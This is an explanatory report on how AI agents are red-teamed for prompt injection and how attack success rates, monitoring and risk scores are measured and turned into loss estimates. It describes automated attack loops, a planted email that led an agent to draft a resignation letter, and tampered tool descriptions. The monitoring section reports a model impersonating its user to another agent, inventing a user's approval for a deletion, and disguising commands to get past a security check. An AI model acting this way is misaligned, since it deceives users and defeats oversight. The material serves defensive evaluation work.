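
| Method | What triggers it | What it measures | What it misses |
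|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for attacks | Runs continuously, and a new kind of successful attack triggers a fix | Whether the attacker can still get through | Kinds of attack the search never reaches |
| Public competition or bug bounty | A date the organisers choose, often before a release | How often skilled people succeed under the rules | Other scenarios, and changes made after it ends |
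| Regression suite | A change to the model, a tool or a prompt | Whether known attacks work again | New attacks |
| Monitoring | Real use | How often a monitor flags something | Anything the monitor doesn't recognise or cover |

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI described a "rapid response loop" for the agent in its Atlas browser. The loop relies on an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning by rewarding successful attempts.

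1. The attacker drafts a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the agent on the draft and returns a record of what the agent did, including its reasoning.
3. The attacker revises the draft, usually several times, before settling on a final version.
4. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, giving priority to the attacks it currently fails to resist.
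5. Engineers use the same records to improve other safeguards, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context.

This search produced the planted email that led to the resignation letter. OpenAI used the attack to harden Atlas, and had given all Atlas users a retrained model by the time it published the post.

OpenAI's attacker has access to the agent's full reasoning, which users don't see, so it learns more from each failure than an outsider could. The attacker also found strategies that hadn't come up in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can add that technique to the testing loop too.

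However, the post doesn't report attack success rates over time, or even before and after the update. It shows that OpenAI found and fixed failures, but not how many remained. A rise in the number of attempts needed to find the next working attack would have been better evidence of progress.

### Later results from GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a July follow-up post, does give some trends, but for OpenAI's models, not Atlas. GPT-Red trains against several defending models at once. It earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger attacks.

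OpenAI has used increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.3. An early version found a class of direct attack that succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct attacks, Sol failed about a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

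These figures probably overstate progress against other attackers, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it, although in environments that were new to the model. Stored attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions still succeeded against Sol 27.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an agent that was already running a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to reprice an expensive item at $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A test of the model alone could have missed these failures, because they also depended on what the harness let the agent do.

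### Competitions and bug bounties

Gray Swan regularly holds new competitions and adds successful attacks to its benchmark. Developers can also pay people to attack a particular model. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a one-week bug bounty hosted by Gray Swan, in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes across 11 new scenarios. The red-teamers didn't know which models they were attacking.

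| Share of attempts that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.3% | 0.41% | 0.1% |
| Text-based tools | 0.83% | 0% | 0.35% |
| Operating a screen | 0.45% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| All scenarios | 1.41% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The overall rate was 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 14.29% for the weakest model in the bounty. The Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, while the other companies' models may have had some.

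The tie between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in the week of expert attacks is misleading, because the two models differed widely in other tests in the same system card. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, compared with 0.31% against Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards, the rates were 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

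The bounty's rules also lowered its attack success rates, because each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model. Someone who had found a reliable attack couldn't keep using it to add more successes.

Anthropic first ran this bounty for Opus 4.8 and ran it again before releasing Sonnet 5, so it recurs with new models but doesn't stay open between them. A model can also miss a round, as Claude Fable 5 did in June because Anthropic had withdrawn it in response to a US export control directive.

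### Rerunning old attacks

A regression suite is a stored set of tests that engineers rerun after a change to check whether anything that used to work has become worse, which they call a regression. A company with an email assistant would rerun the suite after changing the model, and also after connecting a calendar or editing the standing instructions.

Running each attack once isn't enough, because the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose a change raises an attack's success rate from zero to 5%. A single rerun has a 5% chance of revealing the problem. The company would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, since the chance of the attack failing every time is 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

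Published examples mostly involve new models. Gray Swan, for instance, runs its automated attacker unchanged on the latest Claude models. This can show whether a new model is more vulnerable to attack than its predecessor, but not whether adding a calendar tool has made a company's assistant easier to attack.

A regression suite should also include known failures that involve no attacker. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic built a separate test for this behaviour and ran it on its production models, all of which tried to guess or find credentials in every run.

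Anthropic had checked its practice tasks for such flaws, but some of the checks used older models that weren't capable enough to find all the shortcuts. It also hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its process. Old tests may therefore need to be rerun with more capable testers.

Fixing one weakness can also create another. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise planted instructions in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted. A test suite with attacks only in tool results would have shown an improvement.

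Even a broad test suite gives only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could do. Damianakis and Psounis replayed unchanged attacks that had worked on an undefended agent against three added safeguards. Between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked, depending on the safeguard.

### Counting techniques as well as attacks

Readers learn little from a developer's report that its search found 10,000 successful attacks if most of them use the same technique. Damianakis and Psounis propose also measuring *technique coverage*, the share of known techniques that succeed at least once.

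The tool AUTOPI uses a catalogue of 34 attack techniques, divided into 132 narrower versions. For every scenario, it has a language model write an attack using each version. AUTOPI can then revise failed attacks without switching technique. The evaluation compared it with other automated attackers on AgentDojo, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

| Attacker | Scenarios with a successful attack | Techniques that succeeded, out of 34 |
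|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AUTOPI, revising one stored attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AUTOPI, trying every technique | 42.9% | 31 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the broad version of AUTOPI, but more than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer that relied on it would have many examples of one weakness and few or none of several others.

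A general search can also underuse a technique that works well. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which an adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a particular kind of technique, it broke the model in 64%.

Coverage gives a technique that works once the same weight as one that works everywhere, and it doesn't measure how much harm an attack would do. It also tends to rise as more successes are found. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each attacker, AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner shrank, with 22.9 techniques against 20.4.

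The researchers also wrote the catalogue themselves, and a different one would give different results. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant target, AUTOPI succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios, which is too few to conclude much about variety. The researchers sensibly recommend reporting coverage alongside the attack success rate.

### Does training on more attacks help?

Variety also matters because developers train agents on the attacks they find. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. This result comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), not from the AUTOPI study, which didn't retrain any agents.

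He and colleagues used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful attacks on two small models. They then trained each model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate correct behaviour. Finally, they tried three new attack methods on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the results for whichever attack method worked best.

| Model and training | Hijacked tasks after training on the smaller collection | Hijacked tasks after training on the larger collection |
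|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Only the first row shows a large difference, and with 40 tasks even that could be chance. The Llama rows are weak evidence about the effect of collection size, because the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks. The Qwen collections differed more, at 4,282 and 7,132. The experiment shows that a larger collection doesn't reliably produce a more resistant agent. Because it compares one collection with another rather than training with no training, it doesn't show that training on attacks makes agents weaker.

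Zorz adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore higher than they would be for randomly chosen tasks.

He and colleagues think the larger collections mostly repeated a few strategies. They tested this by scoring, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in each collection explained attacks from another source. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. Their system, PIPETTE, gives its attacker an extra reward for successes that earlier strategies don't explain. It reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

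After agents were trained with PIPETTE, attackers that could revise their attacks about 250 times hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks. That is a clear improvement, but it can't be attributed entirely to the variety of attacks, because PIPETTE also changed how the agents trained.

Another study that Damianakis and Psounis discuss gives more direct evidence that training a model on extra attacks can make it more vulnerable. Researchers added automatically generated attacks, most of which followed two templates, to a model's training. An unfamiliar family of attacks then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

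This problem affects continuous loops like the one for Atlas. OpenAI observed in earlier red-teaming work that automated attackers often repeat known strategies. According to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of attacks when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. A loop can therefore keep finding and fixing failures while leaving whole kinds of attack untested.

### Monitoring real use

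Monitoring can catch behaviour that nobody thought to test. Anthropic uses automated tools to review its internal traffic after the fact, including staff's everyday use of Claude and test transcripts. In less than 0.01% of monitored completions, Claude Fable 5.1 got around a restriction, or tried to, to achieve some version of what its user wanted. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce many during one task.

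The cases Anthropic describes include these:

- A second agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 started another agent and gave it an instruction written as if the user had sent it. Auto mode blocked this.
- A deletion required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation approving it, which the user had never written.
- A faulty security check was blocking routine commands. Fable 5.1 rewrote one so that the check wouldn't recognise it, and auto mode blocked the command.

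How much a rate below 0.01% matters depends on the number of completions. Suppose, using invented figures, that the true rate is exactly 0.01% and a typical task takes 200 completions. If cases occur independently, about 2% of tasks will include at least one. A company whose agents produce ten million completions a month would have about 1,000 cases a month.

Like incident rates, this rate depends on which completions the denominator includes. Most completions probably don't involve a restriction, so the rate among those that do could be much higher.

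The figure also excludes cases the monitor missed. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four break-ins it later disclosed. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, was among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

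Customers' agents may behave differently from Anthropic's because they have different tools and read different material. The figure also isn't an estimate of how often agents obey planted instructions. Monitoring may reveal very little about a model with little internal use. Anthropic acknowledged this for Sonnet 5, though its monitoring still caught a few attempts during tests to get around a block on certain websites, some of which succeeded.

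Changes in a monitoring rate can also be hard to explain. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to distort what a user wanted when it passes instructions to other agents. But Anthropic had also changed its internal safeguards and the instructions it gives those agents, and either change could be the cause.

### Keeping results comparable

Testers have to replace attacks that no longer work, but scores from a new test can't be compared directly with earlier scores. Testers can largely solve this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for at least one release, and by running older models on the new test.

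When a benchmark changes, older models need to be retested so that newer ones can be compared with them fairly. On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, about a fifth as high. Opus 5's rate in July was 2.0%, so comparing Fable 5.1 with that earlier result would have suggested that the rate had only halved.

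When Anthropic moved away from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, it reported results for both that benchmark and its replacement in the Sonnet 5 system card. Sonnet 5 was about as resistant to attacks as Opus 4.8 on each. A test that has become too easy is still useful, because a rise in the attack success rate probably means an old weakness has returned. However, a rate near zero is only weak evidence that a model can resist new attacks.

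Testers can't use the overlap to convert old rates into new ones. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 ranked in opposite orders under Gray Swan's two coding attackers, so no single conversion factor fits both models. It is better to publish the old and new series separately.

Retesting older models can also exaggerate progress if the attacker was trained against them. Gray Swan trained its original attacker against Sonnet 4.6. The attacker succeeded in 12.71% of coding attempts against that model and 0.31% against Sonnet 5, about a 41-fold difference, but Anthropic warns that the two rates aren't directly comparable.

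Testers also need to be able to run the old system again. Companies can change or retire the models they host, so Damianakis and Psounis record versions and dates, and they publish every attack they generate so that others can rescore it. A company testing its own agent would also need to save the harness, tools and settings, since a change to any of these could alter the result.

### What official bodies ask for

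NIST's 2012 risk assessment guide includes a separate step for keeping an assessment up to date, in which organisations monitor the factors that affect a risk and revise the assessment when those factors change.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also helped with testing, as one of the partners on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to monitoring their most capable models after release and reporting serious incidents. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets the code. Under the framework, outside evaluators also test versions of its models. Anthropic considers their findings when deciding whether to launch a model, but an agent's tools and permissions can change many times after launch.

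## Can test results be turned into an estimate of expected harm?

Test results can give only a very rough estimate of expected harm. An attack success rate is one of four numbers a company needs to estimate its expected loss, and reliable figures for the other three are scarce. Researchers have found ways to forecast rare failures, limit what an agent does in a single task and score whole products, but none of these methods gives a figure in money or stolen files.

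### From a success rate to a loss

A company could estimate its yearly loss from planted instructions by multiplying four numbers:

expected loss = exposures × success rate × share not caught in time × cost of each

Suppose, using invented figures, that an organization's assistants read 2,000 planted instructions a year and obey 0.5% of them, which makes 10 successful attacks. Staff catch four before they do any damage, and the other six cost $10,000 each, so the expected loss is $60,000 a year.

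| Number | What is public | What is mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Counts of attempts in tests and competitions | How many planted instructions agents meet in ordinary use |
| Success rate | Results for many models and attackers | Rates for a company's own tools, and for attacks nobody has tried yet |
| Share caught | How often some safeguards block dangerous actions in tests | How often people notice a success in time to limit the damage |
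| Cost | A few accounts of incidents, and some severity ratings | Typical losses in money, data or working time |

Blocked attacks are easy to count twice. If a tester ran the attacks with a classifier on, the success rate already accounts for the attacks the classifier blocked, so the share caught should include only those stopped later, such as when a colleague stops a payment.

Errors in the four numbers also multiply. If the exposures, success rate and cost in the example could each be three times higher or lower, the expected loss could be anywhere from about $2,200 to $1.6 million. The extremes are unlikely because some of the errors would probably cancel out, but even with independent errors, a reasonable range runs from about $9,000 to $400,000.

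An average also doesn't show whether losses happen separately or all at once. Suppose an attacker emails a thousand agents the same instruction to leak their users' messages. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of obeying, about one will leak its user's messages. If the agents are so alike that they all obey or all refuse, there is a 99.9% chance that nothing leaks and a 0.1% chance of a thousand leaks at once. The expected number of leaks is one in both cases, but a company that could recover from one leak might not survive a thousand.

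### What zero successes can show

When no attack succeeds in a test, the success rate could still be above zero. Statisticians ask how high it could be before a clean result would become surprising. With n independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the "rule of three" gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the success rate, with 95% confidence. In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode, no attack on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the bound would be about 0.27%. If the ten attempts in a scenario always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 110 independent results, and the bound would be about 2.7%.

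The right figure probably lies between the two. When Anthropic ran the test without safeguards, the 29 successful attempts came from 10 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, they would have come from about 26. So the results of attempts within a scenario were clearly related, though the attempts didn't all succeed or fail together.

Even the lower bound of 0.27% per exposure could allow a lot of harm, because an agent that read 1,000 planted instructions would have about a 93% chance of obeying at least one. A tester would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a success to show that the rate is below one in 100,000.

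Neither bound applies to a new kind of attack, because the calculation treats future attacks as further draws from the pool that the tester used. Anthropic built that pool by testing attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's coding tests show that a precise estimate can be badly misleading. If the original attacker's 8,000 attempts on Claude Opus 5 had been independent, its true success rate would be estimated at between about 2.3% and 3.1%. The stronger attacker's success rate in the same scenarios was 90.93%. More attempts with the original attacker would have narrowed the estimated range without bringing it closer to that figure.

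### Forecasting rare failures

If the attacks or requests after release do resemble those in the test, a tester can learn more from each test prompt than whether it caused a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how close each prompt came to causing a failure and uses the prompts that came closest to forecast failures across a larger number of prompts.

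They call the chance that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 has an elicitation probability of 1%, even though a tester who tried it once would probably record a pass. The method works like this:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by running the prompt many times or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
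2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 1%. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so making the prompt ten times rarer moved the logarithm a third of the way to zero. If the line stays straight, the next two tenfold steps give −3.07 and −2.05. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then succeed about 4.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13%, both higher rates than any prompt in a test of 1,000 would have shown.

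Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect a straight line. To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and tried to forecast the results for the rest from small samples. They used models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

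Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very wrong, although mostly about tiny probabilities. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. A developer deciding whether to release a model should prefer forecasts that are too high to ones that are too low.

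The method did less well when Jones and colleagues used it to forecast whether models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the model favour the bad answer, its forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

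None of these experiments involved an agent using tools. They covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and the prompts used to check the forecasts came from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt and that people may start using a model in new ways. The forecast is therefore better at predicting an agent's own mistakes in familiar work than harm from a determined attacker.

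*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that a forecast based on test results can be wrong when real use includes rare kinds of input that the test lacks. It proposes changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, the developer repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small sample and a large remainder, measures how badly the sample predicts the worst cases in the remainder, and trains the model to reduce that error. This makes failures easier to predict, but not necessarily less common.

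Another approach makes rare failures happen more often on purpose. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and gives each harmful answer a weight:

weight = chance that the original model gives this answer ÷ chance that the unsafe version gives it

The average weight across all samples, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would produce a harmful answer. The method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 runs of the original model would have about a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer. But the tester needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model usually doesn't have. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* also points out that deliberately causing severe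 failures could be dangerous when agents have real tools.

Developers can also test a model on prompts that resemble real use. OpenAI does this to estimate how common certain behaviours will be after release, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the estimates become less informative as the behaviours become rarer. The most harmful failures may be among those that this method measures least well.

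### Limiting an agent by what it has already done

A company can also use measurements to restrict an agent while it works, without first forecasting a loss. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) develops an idea from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Besides checking whether each action is allowed, the system keeps a running total of risk and steps in when the total gets too high. In the paper's example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service again and again. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

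RATION creates a policy for each task. Before the agent sees any outside content, a language model reads the user's request, extracts explicit limits such as "send only to this address" or "at most three emails", and assigns the task to a category. Records of earlier harmless tasks in that category determine which tools the agent may use and set thresholds for the total number of tool calls, calls that change something or contact a third party, and tokens.

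Ordinary software then checks each tool call and blocks any that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by 50%.

By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of earlier tasks stayed under. If new tasks resemble the old ones, between 5% and 15% of harmless tasks should exceed at least one of the three thresholds, so automatically stopping every task that exceeds one would block some legitimate work.

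On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION reduced the attack success rate per run from 38.7% to 16.5% with GPT-5.4. The agent completed 80.4% of ordinary tasks, almost the same share as without RATION. On AgentDyn with GPT-4.1, RATION reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 1.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 68.3% to 63.3%. With CaMeL, only 0.2% of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded, but the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks.

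Most of the improvement came from the explicit limits, which alone reduced AgentDyn's attack success rate to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the running thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. The thresholds accounted for only 4.5 percentage points of the fall, but they stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past the other defenses.

Du and colleagues also used DTap's telecoms scenarios to test RATION against attackers that knew how it worked. They replayed the same attacks on an agent with no safeguard.

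| Attack | No safeguard | RATION | RATION with trusted tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Written by hand | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PAIR, an automated attacker | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Automated search | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The adaptive search succeeded more than twice as often as the stored attacks. Most of the successful attacks had tampered with the descriptions that tell the agent what its tools do, which RATION had treated as trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the success rate of both automated attackers to 1.2%. RATION's measure of risk could not have predicted this weakness, because it counts the agent's actions and doesn't account for who can edit the agent's tools.

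RATION also reduced unsafe behaviour when there was no attacker. In one test, the page a user had asked for was missing, and undefended agents behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses nobody had mentioned. The rate was 25% with the best rival safeguard and zero with RATION.

RATION defines risk as a set of counts and does not estimate losses. An email containing a confidential contract adds one to the count, and so does an email confirming lunch. Du and colleagues suggest that companies define quantities suited to their field. An agent that handles payments could have a dollar limit, which would cap one kind of loss even if no one knew how often attacks occur.

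### Scoring whole products

A company choosing between agents may want a single score for each. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) scores 100 agents. The security firm Adversa AI leads the project, with contributors and reviewers from organisations including the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST and Cisco. Adversa AI has a commercial interest in the subject, but it publishes its scoring rules in enough detail for others to check the arithmetic.

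According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated system built on AI models collects public documents about each agent and scores its default settings. People review the results that the system flags and approve the final list. There are three scores:

- **Attack surface, from 1 to 10.** This combines ten factors, such as outside data, memory and tools. A factor scores worse if researchers have demonstrated an attack on that particular agent. Any agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta gets at least 4.8.
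- **Blast radius, from 1 to 10.** This combines six factors, including access to files, networks and passwords.
- **Defences, from 0 to 15.** This adds up five kinds of control. Approval prompts can earn at most one point out of three if the user can switch them off in a single step.

A defence needs public evidence to earn full marks. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* reports that outsiders can't verify 83% of the defences that developers claim. The rule is sensible for buyers, but a low score may reflect secrecy instead of weakness. Similarly, the penalty for demonstrated attacks may partly reflect an agent's popularity, since popular agents attract more researchers.

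The overall score combines attack surface (A), blast radius (B) and defences (D):

score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

A higher score is supposed to be better, and yet the score rises with blast radius. Two invented agents show what this does.

| Agent | Attack surface | Blast radius | Defences | Score | AIRQ's suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited email sorter | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2.0 | Critical risk |
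| Powerful coding agent | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5.7 | Low risk |

The coding agent can do far more damage and has weaker defences, but it gets the better label. The score is meant to measure how much capability a company can adopt given the defences, so more limited agents score worse. Anyone who read it as expected harm would rank these two agents the wrong way round. The separate scores are more useful because they show where an agent is exposed, but they don't include an attack success rate or the number of attacks an agent is likely to face.

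Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that 40% of the agents had both a large attack surface and weak defences. Coding agents and agents that operate computers were the two worst classes on all three scores. Adversa AI itself calls an agent's placement a starting point for discussion, "not a verdict".

Other schemes, such as RiskRubric from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), begin with tests. RiskRubric combines automated red teaming with public information to score models from 0 to 100 and grade them from A to F. These grades can help a buyer compare models, but estimating a yearly loss from a grade would still require the number of attacks and the cost of each successful one.

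### Ratings based on judgement

For the most severe harms, developers rate risk in words instead of numbers. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low". It raised its assessment to "low" in August and kept that rating for Fable 5.1 in September. The rating covers catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions, so it doesn't measure how often an assistant will leak an email.

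The change followed the break-ins during Anthropic's cyber tests and the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, both described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic said the incidents had made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The incidents were evidence, at least about how reliably Anthropic notices problems, and its argument for a low rating depends heavily on that ability. This conflicts with the conclusion in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company was responding to uncertainty, not new evidence.

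Anthropic's argument resembles the formula for a company's yearly loss. Anthropic breaks the risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this breakdown is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the parts. He also questions Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring, because it found the first break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Even so, he agrees with the "low" rating, because he thinks Anthropic's arguments could be wrong in ways it hasn't considered.

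Outside reviewers have challenged these ratings before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its February 2026 conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low.

A risk rating in words can reflect things that a success rate misses, such as a near miss or a flaw in the monitoring, but nobody can show that the rating was wrong. If "low" means one chance in a thousand to Anthropic and one in a million to a regulator, both could rate a risk "low" while their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. Giving each word a range of probabilities, even a wide one, would reveal the disagreement.

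### Does an attack have a probability?

A more basic objection to all these estimates is that attackers, unlike storms, can change what they do in response to published results. If a developer publishes figures showing that its agent is weakest on desktops, attackers may concentrate on desktops, making the old estimate of how often desktop attacks occur wrong. On this view, the chance of an attack depends on choices that attackers haven't made yet, so past frequencies are of little use in estimating it.

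The usual reply is that insurers and security teams already estimate such risks. Insurers cover burglary, for example, even though burglars also choose their targets. The probability of a burglary can change, as long as total losses across many customers change slowly enough for insurers to adjust their prices. Insurers can also limit what they pay if their estimates are wrong. Security teams have even less data, but they still have to divide a budget, and doing so implicitly treats each risk as large or small even if they refuse to estimate it.

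This reply is convincing for routine attacks, such as the same planted email sent to thousands of companies. It is weaker for a new technique that works on every copy of a popular agent. There is little history to learn from, and spreading risk across customers doesn't help much if one attack can hit them all in the same week.

A company can avoid guessing how often targeted attacks happen by assuming that one is under way. It then estimates how likely the attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do. An answer such as "a persistent attacker would probably get in and could take one mailbox" is often enough to decide whether the agent should have access to that mailbox, though it isn't an expected yearly loss.

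### Measuring the attacker's cost

Testers could also estimate how much money or time an attack takes, partly from success rates. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average. That is about 1,400 attempts at the 0.07% rate for Fable 5.1 on desktops, and about 1.1 at the 90.93% rate for Opus 5 in coding.

If each attempt cost $1 (an invented figure), a success would cost about $1,400 in the desktop test and $1.10 in the coding test. An attacker who expected to make $100 from each success would profit from attacking the coding agent but lose money attacking the desktop agent. This comparison requires a guess about how much attackers would gain, but not a prediction of how many there will be.

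The number of attempts is a poor measure of an attack's cost because it leaves out the work of developing the attack. Someone might spend $50,000 finding a technique that works on a popular agent and then use it on 10,000 people, which spreads the development cost to $5 per person. The same $50,000 would be a strong deterrent if the technique worked against only one company. A useful measure would separate the cost of finding an attack from the cost of reusing it. Developers mostly publish neither figure, although they often publish how many attempts the attacker had.

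In one experiment, Jones and colleagues come close to measuring the resources an attack requires. They gave an automated red-teamer a fixed computing budget, which it could spend on many prompts from a model that uses little computing per prompt or fewer from one that uses more. They used their forecasts to predict which model would produce the most effective prompt. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. When the choice of model made more than a hundredfold difference to the result, they were right 79% of the time. A tester could use the same kind of forecast to report how an attacker's best result improves as the budget grows.

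Any estimate of what it costs to find an attack would date quickly, because better and cheaper models lower that cost. The cost matters less to an attacker who has a government's budget and wants one company's secrets. The estimate also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, such as replying to the wrong thread, because nobody has to spend anything to cause them.
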